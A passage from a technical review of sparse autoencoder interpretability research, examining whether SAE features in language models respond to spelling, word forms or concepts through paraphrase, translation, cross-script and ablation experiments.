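where $v_1$ is the direction of a cue that keeps recurring, such as the word "wait", and $a$ is its strength. The vector $g$ stands for everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and the next. It is random, has an average squared length of 1, and spreads over $k-1$ other directions. With a sparsity penalty $\lambda$, the SAE keeps at most this fraction of the varying part's squared length, on average:

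$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

When $b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the SAE keeps at most 48 per cent of the varying part if it is spread over 16 directions. If it is spread over 100, the SAE keeps at most 1.4 per cent, because nearly every component is too small to outweigh the penalty. A cue of strength 1 lies along one direction and keeps three quarters of its strength.

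If the same model held for "park", the word's root would be the stable cue, and the many ways of describing a park without the word would be the varying part. But the model assumes that these descriptions share no direction of their own, whereas on the conceptual reading they do. If "park" and "public garden" shared a direction for their meaning, it would be as stable as the cue, and the SAE could keep it. A shared direction seems more likely for a concrete idea such as a park than for reasoning in general. Ma and colleagues offer the model as motivation for their experiments, not as a proof.

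To find candidate features, they compared passages of step-by-step reasoning with ordinary web text and took the 100 features in each SAE whose activity differed most. They measured this with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread within the groups. They then ranked the tokens in the reasoning texts by each candidate's average activation on them, and did the same for sequences of two and three tokens.

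They inserted the top-ranked tokens into the web text in several ways. They put three single tokens at the start, scattered them through the passage, or used them to replace random words. They also inserted two two-token sequences, one three-token sequence, or tokens together with the words that usually come before them. The method with the largest effect determined the feature's class:

| Class | Cohen's d after insertion |
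|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not statistically significant |

Across 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, between 45 and 90 per cent of the candidates fell into one of the three token-driven classes. These figures include some small effects. If activations followed a bell curve, a passage with inserted tokens would activate a feature more strongly than an unaltered one about 56 per cent of the time at a d of 0.2, and about 71 per cent at a d of 0.8 (50 per cent would mean no effect). In the 14 combinations in Ma and colleagues' main breakdown, the top class alone contains 23 to 66 per cent of the candidates. Taking the best result from several methods also pushes features towards the higher classes.

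The researchers then examined 248 of the context-dependent features. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guessed what each feature detects and wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was text that fitted the guess but contained no reasoning. It counted if the feature reached half of its highest activation on the original reasoning samples. The second was a paraphrase of a reasoning passage that had strongly activated the feature. It counted if the activation fell below 5 per cent of the same maximum. The model had up to ten rounds and could stop after finding three of each kind.

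None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". But a search that runs until it finds counterexamples shows only that they exist, not how often the features go wrong. A feature that follows the meaning 95 per cent of the time could still fail such a test.

The insertion result reveals little about word-form features. The selection method favours cue words, because recurring words are among the clearest differences between worked solutions and web text. More importantly, unlike "wait", which often appears without any backtracking, "triangle" seldom appears without the idea of a triangle. If a feature fires when someone inserts "triangle" into a recipe, it could be responding to the spelling, the word or the concept. Inserting an ambiguous word such as "park" at a random point doesn't settle which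 meaning it has there, so a better test is a sentence that clearly uses it about parking cars.

The paraphrases would transfer more easily. A language model could rewrite the passages that most strongly activate a triangle feature without using any form of the word "triangle", and a researcher could then count how many still activate it.

### The meaning without the words

Wang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on five types of reasoning, including planning and backtracking. For each type, a language model wrote 500 passages of about 280 to 420 words. The researchers used 400 of these to choose one feature from each SAE and kept the other 100 for testing. They set each feature's threshold so that the feature fired on at most 5 per cent of 208 unrelated documents.

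The language model then wrote two new versions of each test passage. The cue-free version kept the type of reasoning but avoided the usual cue words, their morphological variants and close equivalents. The cue-only version kept the topic and two words on which the token-level SAEs' features had fired, but contained no reasoning of that type. The two versions test the same features under changed wording and changed meaning, respectively.

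The Mean-Chunk SAE's backtracking feature fired on 66 per cent of the cue-free passages. The backtracking features from the two token-level SAEs (the ordinary one and the Temporal one, which favours similar features on neighbouring tokens) fired on fewer than 5 per cent. That may be no better than chance, since the thresholds allowed them to fire on up to 5 per cent of unrelated documents.

The researchers also averaged two rates across all five types of reasoning: how often a feature fired on cue-free passages, and how often it did not fire on cue-only passages, which had the cue words but not the reasoning. A feature that never fired would score 50 per cent. The ordinary SAE scored 46.6 per cent and the Temporal SAE 25.9 per cent. The Temporal SAE's two rates therefore add up to 51.8, which means its features fired on at least 48 per cent of the cue-only passages. Three versions of Joint-Chunk,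 a design that combines Mean-Chunk with Cross-Chunk, scored between 59 and 64 per cent, which is better than never firing but still far from reliable detection.

The test puts the token-level SAEs at a disadvantage for two reasons. First, the cue-free versions leave out the words on which their features had fired, while the cue-only versions include such words. Second, a token-level feature can fire on every token in a passage, whereas a chunk-level feature has only a few chances to fire. When the researchers grouped the ordinary SAE's activity into chunks and reset the threshold, the share of cue-only passages on which its backtracking feature wrongly fired fell by 24 percentage points, but the share of original passages it detected also fell, by 31 points.

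The result also does not show that the token-level SAEs lack a feature for backtracking. The researchers chose one feature for each type of reasoning using passages that often contained cue words, which could favour a feature that detects those words over a weaker one that responds to the meaning.

For word forms, the most useful part of the design is removing morphological variants. A proper test of a triangle feature would remove "triangles" and "triangular" as well as "triangle". Long paraphrases are also a problem, because no single token in "a shape with three straight sides" means "triangle". A token-level feature might fire on "sides", where the model has read the whole phrase, or it might not fire at all. A one-word substitute, such as "sofa" for "couch", is a fairer test when one exists.

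### When the whole pattern follows meaning

Meaning may also show up in the combined activity of many features, even if no single feature tracks it. Wang and colleagues tested this by taking a passage and searching 749 candidates for another passage from the same document, using pairs with few words in common. When they ranked the candidates by the similarity of all their feature values, the right passage was in the top five 64.1 per cent of the time with the Temporal SAE and 77.0 per cent with the Cross-Chunk SAE, compared with less than 1 per cent for random guessing. So the token-level SAE that did worst with individual reasoning features still held a lot of information that didn't depend on shared words. Some of this information may concern a document's style rather than its meaning.

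*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, the third part of a series on the discussion site LessWrong, is a smaller study that found a similar contrast. It compares different ways of writing the same thing. One set includes "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight". The study used 241 such sets, containing 688 texts, from seven categories including mathematics, computer code and formal English. It examined four layers each of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 9B.

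For every combination of topic and form, such as simple arithmetic in symbols, the author picked out "specialist" features that fired on many texts of that kind and few texts on other topics. A specialist could also fire on other forms of the same topic, so a feature that fired on subtraction in any notation could have qualified for all three forms, but few did. The author compared the lists of specialists using the Jaccard similarity, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. It averaged 0.15 for GPT-2 small and 0.18 for Gemma. Two lists of five features have a similarity of 0.11 if they share one feature and 0.25 if they share two, so the typical overlap was between one and two features out of five. About a third of the pairs shared none.

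The full set of feature values gave the opposite result. For GPT-2 small, the average cosine similarity was about 0.5 between texts on the same topic in different forms, and 0.14 between texts on different topics. For Gemma, the corresponding figures are 0.83 and 0.70 in the summary but 0.93 and 0.80 in the discussion, a gap of 0.13 either way. Texts also clustered more tightly by topic than by form, but the difference was only 0.04 for GPT-2 small and 0.08 for Gemma, on a scale from -1 to 1.

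"8-3" and "Five times three" are both arithmetic but mean different things, so the overall pattern could group texts by topic without representing their meanings. Writing "8-3" in words also replaces nearly every token, a much bigger change than adding a plural ending.

Some of the sets contain related word forms. "I think the meeting went pretty well" appears beside "She thinks the meeting went pretty well", and "I'm planning a trip" beside "There are plans for a trip". In the formal English category, "We observed the phenomenon" becomes "We saw this happen", which changes the wording but keeps most of the meaning. The reported averages don't separate these cases, but a researcher could use the same texts to test how individual features respond to "plans" and "planning", or to "observed" and "saw".

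### Changing a word's form

In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) made smaller edits. They listed 145 linguistic phenomena in English and Chinese, and for each one collected 50 sentence pairs that differ, as far as possible, only in that phenomenon. For suffixes that turn a word into a verb, one pair changes "solidify their position in the market" to "make their position in the market solid". They ran both sentences in each pair through Llama 3.1 8B and looked for features that fired on one but not the other.

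Each feature received two scores, both probabilities. Sufficiency is how often adding the phenomenon turns the feature on, among pairs where the feature was off without the phenomenon. Necessity is how often removing the phenomenon turns the feature off, among pairs where the feature was on with the phenomenon present. The features selected for English morphology averaged 0.73 for sufficiency and 0.80 for necessity.

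Jing and colleagues found a past-tense feature that fired on all 80 past-tense sentences and on none of the 80 sentences for each of four other endings, "-er", "-ing", "-less" and "-ness". Unlike a cross-form feature, which groups words by root, this feature groups them by inflection. It shows that an SAE can give an inflection its own feature, and it supports the theory section's premise of separate root and inflection parts.

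This experiment doesn't show whether the feature detects past time or the letters "ed". None of the four control endings contains those letters in that order, so a pure spelling detector might also have passed the test with regular verbs. Irregular forms such as "taught" and lookalikes such as "hundred" would be a good test. The dataset already has a separate category for irregular past tenses.

The same pairs could help to find root features, which should fire on both "solid" and "solidify", whereas a feature for "-ify" should fire only on the second. This wouldn't distinguish the lexical reading from the conceptual one, because the edit keeps both the root and most of the meaning. To distinguish them, one would need to add "strengthen their position", which drops the root, and "a solid block of ice", which uses it in another sense.

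The pairs would also need checking. One published example changes "stabilize the situation" to "stable the situation", which isn't grammatical. If a feature turns off after this edit, the cause might be the missing suffix or the broken grammar.

### Both tests on the same word forms

None of the studies covered here varied both the meaning and the wording for the same set of cross-form features. The studies by Ma and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues come closest, since they varied both for the same features, but those were reasoning features. PS-Eval changes only the meaning, and the LessWrong study changes only the wording.

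The word families that Cho and colleagues found would be a natural place to start. "Follow" can mean going after a car or understanding an argument, and both meanings have substitutes with a different spelling, such as "tail" and "understand". For each meaning, a researcher could write sentences with "follow", "follows" and "followed", then replace the verb, and record the feature's value every time. The changed-meaning test would need features from deeper layers, however, because most of the features Cho and colleagues found in GPT-2 small are in layer 0, where the activation may not yet contain any context. Only the changed-wording test would work for "Egypt", "Egyptian" and "Egyptians", because they have no common second meaning.

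## Other languages and scripts: does the feature follow the meaning?

A paraphrase of "triangle" takes several words, and it is hard to write one without reusing some of the original wording. A translation often avoids both problems. The Russian "треугольник" is a single word and shares no characters with "triangle". A feature that fires on both can't be matching letters or word pieces, and it isn't tied to one English word and its forms.

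Translation also separates the senses of an ambiguous word like "park". Spanish uses "parque" for a green space and "estacionar" for parking a car. A feature for the concept of a park should fire on "parque" but not on "estacionar".

The test is weaker when two languages share a word. French and English both spell "triangle" the same way, so a spelling detector would pass. Russian borrowed its word for a park, "парк", and a model that has learned how the two alphabets correspond might connect it to "park" by its letters. Association can also weaken the test, because bilingual dictionaries and phrasebooks print "park" next to "parque". The table of probes in the background section lists no response to "parque" as the prediction of the association reading, but that holds only if the two words seldom appear in the same text.

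People write Serbian in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, so researchers can change a word's spelling without changing the word. For example, "trougao" and "троугао" both spell the word for "triangle". A feature that detects letters in one alphabet should not fire on the other, while a lexical or conceptual feature should fire on both.

### One language in two alphabets

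*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used Serbian in this way. The study took 300 sentences from FLORES+, a public collection of professional translations, in four versions: English, Russian, Serbian in Latin letters and Serbian in Cyrillic. It paired each version with a paraphrase and with a randomly chosen, unrelated sentence of similar length in the same language and alphabet. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and native speakers checked them and corrected the faulty ones.

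Karne ran all 3,600 texts through Google's Gemma 3 27B and recorded which SAE features were active at the last token of each. The measure of agreement was again Jaccard similarity, here called overlap. If one text activates features A, B, C and D, and another activates C, D and E, they share two of the five features, so the overlap is 0.4.

These are the averages across all layers:

| What differs between the two texts | Example | Overlap |
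|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Serbian in Latin and in Cyrillic | 0.73 |
| Wording | English and an English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Alphabet, language and wording | English and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All of these, and the meaning | English and an unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

At one middle layer, about 22 features were active per text on average. At that count, an overlap of 0.39 means that an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share about 12 features, while unrelated sentences share about 5. The overlap peaked at 0.57, or about 16 shared features, in the lower-middle layers.

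The overlap of 0.73 in the first row is evidence against the idea that the features generally follow spelling, because most of the active features stayed the same when every letter changed. The Cyrillic versions also split into more tokens (45 on average, against 39.5), but this difference explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in overlap. The same pattern appeared in two smaller Gemma models, in a much wider SAE and in Llama 3.1 8B, although the overlaps in Llama were lower.

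None of this shows that any particular feature is conceptual. Some of the 12 shared features could respond to a broad topic, or to the style of a news report or travel guide, which a translation keeps but a random partner often doesn't share. Others could respond to numbers, since the paraphrases had to keep numbers unchanged and both languages use the same digits. Such features can give a set a high overlap even if several others in it track only English words.

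The study also compares features only at the last token of each sentence, usually a full stop, so it covers only the information the model has carried to the end. A feature that fires only on "triangle" in the middle of a sentence isn't in either set. The study is therefore better evidence about how the model represents whole sentences than about cross-form features.

### Why the labels can still fail

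Karne then tested individual features and their auto-interpretation labels. The test began with every case in which a feature fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and kept those where the label described a topic or meaning. If the label is right, the feature should also fire on other versions of the sentence. The miss rate is the percentage of cases in which it doesn't:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
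|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

At layer 53, the two Serbian versions average 30.1 per cent, about four times the rate for English paraphrases but only about twice the Russian rate. The gap with English is the largest in the table. The selection favours English and Russian because every feature had already fired on one version of the sentence in each of those languages, so Karne treats the gap between Serbian and the other two as an upper bound.

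The comparison between the alphabets doesn't have this problem, because the two Serbian texts differ only in their letters. At layer 53, features failed to fire on the Cyrillic text 1.35 times as often as on the Latin one. For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian.

These misses are compatible with the large overlaps. With a miss rate of 30 per cent, the features still fired on 70 per cent of the Serbian versions, whereas at the same layer they fired on only about 4 per cent of unrelated Serbian sentences. So most of them respond to something that survives translation, but not reliably enough for a label to predict every case. Karne adds that when one feature misses, a more general one may fire in its place. The features together could then represent the meaning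 even when the one with the obvious label does not fire.

The labels account for some of the misses. Karne inspected 60 misses by hand and found that 92 per cent of the labels described the feature's top passages at least partly. But the labelled concept was present, at least partly, in only 58 per cent of the sentences that the features had missed. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. It did not fire on the Cyrillic version, but this can't count as a failure to recognise emergency preparedness, because the sentence isn't about that. Karne did this check alone and knew which script each feature had missed, so the percentages are rough.

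A miss also means only that the feature was inactive on the last token. A feature labelled "mice" counted as missing a Cyrillic sentence about diabetic mice, but it could have fired on the Serbian word for mice earlier in the sentence. Checking every token would show whether the model failed to recognise the word or just didn't carry the information to the last token.

Karne suggests that features work best on the kinds of text the model saw most in training. In a large public crawl, English is the main language of 40 to 45 per cent of web pages, Russian of 6 to 7 per cent and Serbian of less than 0.3 per cent. Serbian websites use Latin letters more often than Cyrillic. The miss rates follow the same order, but with only three languages, two of them closely related, this is weak evidence at best. The late-layer gap was also wider in smaller models. With the same labelling model, the Serbian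 miss rate was 54 per cent in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma, 33 per cent in the 12-billion one and 26 per cent in the 27-billion one.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) studies the effect of training data more directly, by training models on different mixtures of languages. The models used nearly identical representations across languages, and language-specific processing emerged in later layers. That fits the finding that the Serbian gap grows with depth, but it doesn't explain the difference between alphabets.

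### Single concepts in several languages

The best-known examples of individual multilingual features come from Anthropic. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, first published in 2024, Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. They describe the features as multilingual and responsive to images as well as text.

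Anthropic's most famous feature fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. In a summary of the work, Anthropic reports that the feature fires on the bridge's English name and on discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese, Greek and other languages. It also fires on pictures of the bridge. Neither the spelling reading nor the lexical reading can explain a response to a picture.

Examples like these show what a feature can respond to, but not how often it misses the bridge in Greek or what else makes it fire. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, objects that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The feature's name comes from its strongest activations and may not describe the weak ones. The bridge's name is also an easier case than "triangle" or "follow", because a proper name refers to one object and has few forms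 or competing senses.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied ordinary words in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their features come from cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs but learn to reproduce the output of the MLP blocks instead of the activation they read. When they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same core features for smallness and for opposites were active each time. English "small", French "petit" and Chinese "小" have no spelling in common, so this result is stronger evidence that the features follow meaning than any list of English word forms could provide.

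The researchers also tested the features by intervening on them. According to a reader's review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, three kinds of swap worked well: asking for a synonym instead of an opposite, replacing "small" with "hot", and changing the language. If researchers can change the concept without changing the language, the model must represent the two at least partly separately. Like the bridge example, this one was chosen, so it doesn't show what share of features behave this way.

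Counting the features that are active across languages does not show what share of them follow meaning. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* examined a model built for more than 70 languages, using an SAE with 16,384 features at layer 28 of 36. It classified about 76 per cent of the features as "universal", 6 per cent as specific to one script and 1.4 per cent as specific to one language. A feature counted as universal if its activity was spread widely across scripts, whether or not the texts shared a meaning, so a feature for full stops could qualify. One universal feature fires on ordinal numbers (words such as "first" and "second") in six scripts, which looks more like a concept.

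In the same report, an average of about 645 features were active per token in Irish, 143 in English and 90 in Gujarati. With these averages, even if all 90 features active on a Gujarati token were also active on its Irish translation, the Jaccard overlap would be only 90/645, or about 0.14. A low score can therefore reflect the number of active features instead of a difference in meaning.

The closest example for word forms comes from Muchane and colleagues, whose marriage feature responds in English, Hindi and Serbian and has a child feature for the "divorce" words. Testing the child feature on the Hindi and Serbian words for divorce would show whether it groups forms of an English word or expressions of a concept.

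### One inflection across many words

Translation can also test features that group words by inflection, such as one that fires on "triangles", "dogs" and "women", because languages mark the plural in different ways. Turkish adds "-lar" or "-ler", so a feature that fires on both Turkish and English plurals can't be detecting a final "s".

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for such features in 23 languages. They studied the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, whose training text was mostly English, and Aya 23 8B, a model designed to be multilingual. For each language and each grammatical property, such as number, tense or gender, they trained a classifier to detect the property from the model's activations. They estimated how much each SAE feature influenced the classifier's output and kept the 32 most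 influential.

The Jaccard overlap of these features between languages was as high as one half, which is about 21 shared features for two lists of 32. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. The overlap between different grammatical properties was only 13.9 per cent on average, so the shared features weren't just ones that affected every classifier. Masculine gender and singular number were an exception at 40.6 per cent, probably because many languages express both in a single ending or pronoun.

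To test how much the classifiers relied on shared features, the researchers set groups of features to zero. In Llama 3, removing every feature that was influential in at least two languages cut average accuracy to 61 per cent. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features cut it to 64 per cent. A small group of features therefore contains most of the grammatical information that the classifiers use.

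That result concerns only the classifiers. To test the model's own output, Brinkmann and colleagues had it translate sentences between English, French, German and Turkish while they held one shared feature at an artificially high or low value. They counted a success when the translation changed in the intended way, for example from present to past tense. Changing one feature was often enough, and it rarely affected other grammatical properties. But some properties were hard to change, some outputs were nonsense, and the researchers had to tune the strength of the intervention for each property and language. They also chose the features by hand.

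The past-tense feature that Jing and colleagues found may have been responding to the letters "ed". Brinkmann and colleagues found past-tense features that also work in languages without that ending, but they used a different SAE, so the earlier feature could still be detecting spelling.

### What a plural feature shows

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, traced how plural information passes from a noun to its verb. After "The dogs that the woman sees", a model should prefer "are" to "is" to agree with "dogs", even though the nearest noun, "woman", is singular. They trained SAEs on many parts of Pythia 70M and, for comparison, on the embedding tables of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

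They first looked for features with clearly different values on singular and plural nouns. Then they gave the feature on a plural noun the value it has in the matching singular sentence, and the reverse, and measured the effect on the next verb. Their score, $B$, compares the probabilities of singular and plural forms for 367 verbs, with more weight on the likelier verbs. The strength of a feature is the share of the normal difference that the swap produces:

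$$\text{strength} = \frac{B_{\text{changed}} - B_{\text{plural}}}{B_{\text{singular}} - B_{\text{plural}}}$$

Suppose $B$ is 2 after "The dog that the woman sees" and -1 after "The dogs that the woman sees". If lowering the plural feature on "dogs" raises the score from -1 to 0.5, the strength is 1.5/3 = 0.5, halfway to the singular sentence. For sentences of this kind, the strongest embedding feature in each model gave these results:

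| Model | Making a plural noun singular | Making a singular noun plural |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.69 |

A single feature can thus account for around half of the effect of a noun's number on the verb. However, the features' effects must overlap. Pythia has eight such features, and their strengths for making nouns singular add up to 3.6, while separate shares could add up to at most 1.

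The researchers found that almost all the number features in the embeddings mark the plural. They conclude that these models treat the singular as the default and add something for the plural, as English does with most nouns. This would also explain why it was easier to make nouns singular than plural in Pythia and Gemma, though the reverse was true for Llama's main feature.

Another intervention explains a common mistake in verb agreement. In "The boys that the mother", the next verb should agree with "mother", but Pythia copies information about the plural "boys" onto the words that follow. One feature carries this information, and when the researchers removed it from "mother", the model's preference for a singular verb increased.

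The researchers also found a feature that promotes plural verbs, including "are", "have" and "seem". Among the 100 tokens it promotes most are French "sont" ("they are"), Italian "hanno" ("they have") and Portuguese "são" ("they are"). "Sont" and "são" look nothing like "are" or "have", so English spelling alone can't explain the feature. But the researchers read the list from the model's weights, and all their test sentences were English, so they didn't test whether the feature helps the model choose a verb in French. All three foreign words are forms of "be" or "have", so the model may have learned them as translations of "are" and "have" without a general representation of plural verbs.

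The plural features for nouns group words by more than their inflection. In Pythia, one responds mainly to people ("women", "farmers", "employees"), another to objects ("lamps", "trucks", "triangles"), and a third to words connected with art, learning and religion ("poems", "saints", "songs"). "Women" has no final "s", which counts against a spelling explanation. But a feature that separates plural people from plural objects represents part of the noun's meaning as well as its number. Gemma and Llama each have one dominant plural feature. This may be because they are larger models, but their SAEs also have only about half as many features per activation dimension, which leaves less room for the plural to split into several features.

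Plural features support the theory section's premise that an activation combines a root part with an inflection part. Li and Subramani's classifiers also supported it, and the swaps add evidence that the model uses the inflection part when it predicts a verb. In the toy calculation, a plural feature always appeared alongside root features that fired on every form of a word.

In a real dictionary, a plural feature doesn't guarantee a matching root feature. When the plural feature for objects fires on "triangles", the rest of the activation could come from a feature that also fires on "triangle", or from one that fires only on "triangles". Even a feature that fired on both could represent the spelling, the word or the shape, and separating out the plural doesn't determine which.

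## Interventions: what changes when the feature is removed or amplified

A feature might fire on "triangle", "triangles" and "triangular" without the model using the grouping. To find out what a feature does, researchers change its value while the model runs and compare the output with that of a normal run.

### Removing and adding a direction

Ablation sets the feature to zero. If its value at some token is $z_i$ and its decoder direction is $d_i$, this is the same as subtracting its contribution from the activation:

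$$x' = x - z_i d_i$$

Steering adds the direction instead. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, set the strength with two numbers: $a_{\max}$, the highest value of any feature on the prompt, and a factor $s$ that they choose. They replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and add the direction to it:

$$\hat{x}' = \hat{x} + s\,a_{\max}\,d_i$$

The later layers then run as usual, and the researchers read the logits for the next token. If one token's logit falls by 1 and the others stay the same, its odds of coming next drop to about 37 per cent of what they were.

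If a researcher removes a "park" feature, all four readings predict lower logits for "park" and "parks". The spelling reading also predicts a lower logit for the lookalike "Parker". The lexical reading predicts lower logits for "parking" and "parked", but not for "Parker" or the near-synonym "playground". The conceptual reading predicts lower logits for "playground" and Spanish "parque", but not for "parking". The association reading predicts a lower logit for "Recreation" and perhaps for "playground". Under each reading, amplifying the feature should raise the same logits that removing it lowers.

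These predictions assume that a feature promotes the same kind of words it fires on. Liu and Deng point out that ablation removes only what the feature adds to the activation, so it can't test what makes the feature fire.

### Deleting features that favour one word

Cho and colleagues ran the largest set of ablations on features of this kind. They used the features they had selected by matching decoder directions to token embeddings, and ran the models on 4,096 128-token passages of web text. Wherever a feature fired, they deleted it and recorded the change in the logit of its matching token. They compared each feature with randomly chosen controls from the same SAE whose average activation was between half and twice that of the feature.

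The tests covered every layer of seven combinations of model and SAE, 208 layers in all. In 178 of them, deleting the selected features lowered the token's logit significantly more than deleting the controls did, after a correction for the number of tests. Of the 30 layers without a significant result, 24 were in the smallest of these models, Gemma 3 1B.

| Model | SAEs | Significant layers | Median logit change | Features whose token kept its rank |
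|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | -0.0024 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | -0.0050 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | -0.0055 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | -0.0030 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | -0.0270 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | -0.3744 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | -0.0031 | 96% |

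Deleting a typical feature has a significant but very small effect on the prediction. A change of -0.0024 lowers a token's odds by about a quarter of one per cent. The median for the controls in the same SAEs was only -0.00006. Llama 3.1 8B is the exception, with a median that lowers the odds by about 31 per cent.

The logit's position also matters. A feature for "triangle" fires mostly at "triangle", where the logits are for the next token. The test therefore largely measures how likely the model is to repeat "triangle" immediately. That is a reasonable way to detect a link between a feature and a token, but it doesn't measure whether the model can still use the word.

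Some of the effect could also come from how the researchers chose the features. If a feature's decoder direction points towards a token's embedding, subtracting it may lower that token's logit whatever the feature's role. To check this, Cho and colleagues compared the selected features with the other features that pointed most closely towards the same embeddings. The selected features still had a significantly larger effect in eight of the nine layers tested. In layer 1 of Llama, however, the average change was -1.91 for the selected features and -1.32 for these stricter controls, so direction alone may explain much of the effect there. The controls were also an imperfect match, because few other features point so closely at a single token.

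### Early and late layers

In the Gemma models, subtracting the feature's direction lowered the token's logit more in later layers. For the Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the average change was -0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and -0.262 in the last. This makes sense because a direction subtracted near the end passes through few layers before the model makes its prediction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average change was instead largest in layer 1, at -1.83, and had shrunk to -0.11 by layer 30.

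Early deletions disturbed the layers that followed. Cho and colleagues measured this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final prediction step to an activation from an earlier layer. In at least 92 per cent of the Gemma models' layers, a deletion significantly changed the token's score in some later layer, compared with 31 per cent of layers in Llama and 34 per cent in DeepSeek-R1. In the Gemma models, deletions in the first quarter of layers caused 4 to 16 times as much total disturbance as deletions in the last quarter.

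However, changing a feature in an early layer can disturb more later layers. In a model with 26 layers, the first six have an average of 22.5 layers after them, and the last six have an average of 2.5. If the total adds up the changes over all later layers, it would be nine times larger for early features even if they disrupted each later layer no more than late features do.

### Why a feature can matter in one SAE and be replaceable in another

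The last column of the table shows what Cho and colleagues call recovery. They used the logit lens to rank the matching token among all tokens before and after the deletion, at the same layer. A feature counts as recovered if the token's new rank is no more than twice the old one, with some leeway for tokens near the top. The researchers take high recovery to mean that other features make up for the deleted one.

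With Gemma Scope, recovery was 62 to 71 per cent on the Gemma 2 models and 91 per cent on Gemma 3 1B. With Llama Scope, it was 96 to 98 per cent. Yet Llama 3.1 8B, with 98 per cent recovery, also had by far the largest median drop in the final logit. Both results can be true because recovery is based on the token's rank at the layer of the deletion, while the logit is a score at the end of the model. Rank may also be a poor measure in Llama because the model uses separate tables for reading and predicting tokens. If the logit lens ranks "triangle" 30,000th before the deletion, it can fall another 30,000 places and still count as recovered.

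The researchers ran Gemma Scope and Llama Scope on different models, though they describe the contrast between them as a difference between SAEs on the same model. The same-model comparison is between Gemma Scope and BatchTopK, a type of SAE that caps the number of active features across a batch of inputs. On Gemma 3 1B, recovery was 91 per cent with Gemma Scope and 68 per cent with BatchTopK. In layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, both SAEs have a feature for the token "al", as in "et al." Deleting that feature lowered the logit by 0.38 with Gemma Scope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK.

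This can happen because an SAE only describes the activation, and two SAEs can divide the same activation differently, for example when they are trained from different starting weights. Suppose a model's activation at some token contributes 9 to the logit of "triangle". If one SAE puts all of this into a single feature, deleting the feature removes the full 9. If another SAE trained on the same model splits it equally among three features, deleting any one of them removes only 3, and "triangle" may still be the top prediction.

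A tighter limit on active features should make each one affect the output more. Cho and colleagues found this for TopK SAEs on layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, where the average logit change was -0.036 with 100 active features and -0.152 with 25. But JumpReLU SAEs showed no such trend. The change was about -0.04 whether 14 or 95 features were active on average, so the limit is at best part of the explanation.

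A negative result is hard to interpret for word forms. Suppose deleting a root feature makes the model less likely to predict "triangle" but not "triangles". The feature might have nothing to do with the plural, or a separate feature for "triangles" might have absorbed a copy of the root direction. Deleting every feature that fires on "triangles", first one at a time and then together, would help distinguish these cases.

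### Deleting features that promote related words

Liu and Deng tested features that promote a coherent list of tokens, with coherence judged partly by spelling. They sampled 100 such features from each of eight layers in Gemma 2 9B and eight in Llama 3.1 8B. For each feature, they took the text on which it fires most strongly, cut the text off at the token where the feature peaks, and set the feature to zero. They recorded the absolute change in the logit of the token that the feature promotes most.

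The control for each feature was another feature from the same layer that fired at the same token and had a decoder direction of nearly the same length, but promoted no coherent list. The researchers found such a control for 51 to 99 of the 100 features in each layer. The selected feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs. Its median effect ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. A drop of 0.8 cuts a token's odds by about half, and a drop of 7.1 by a factor of more than a thousand.

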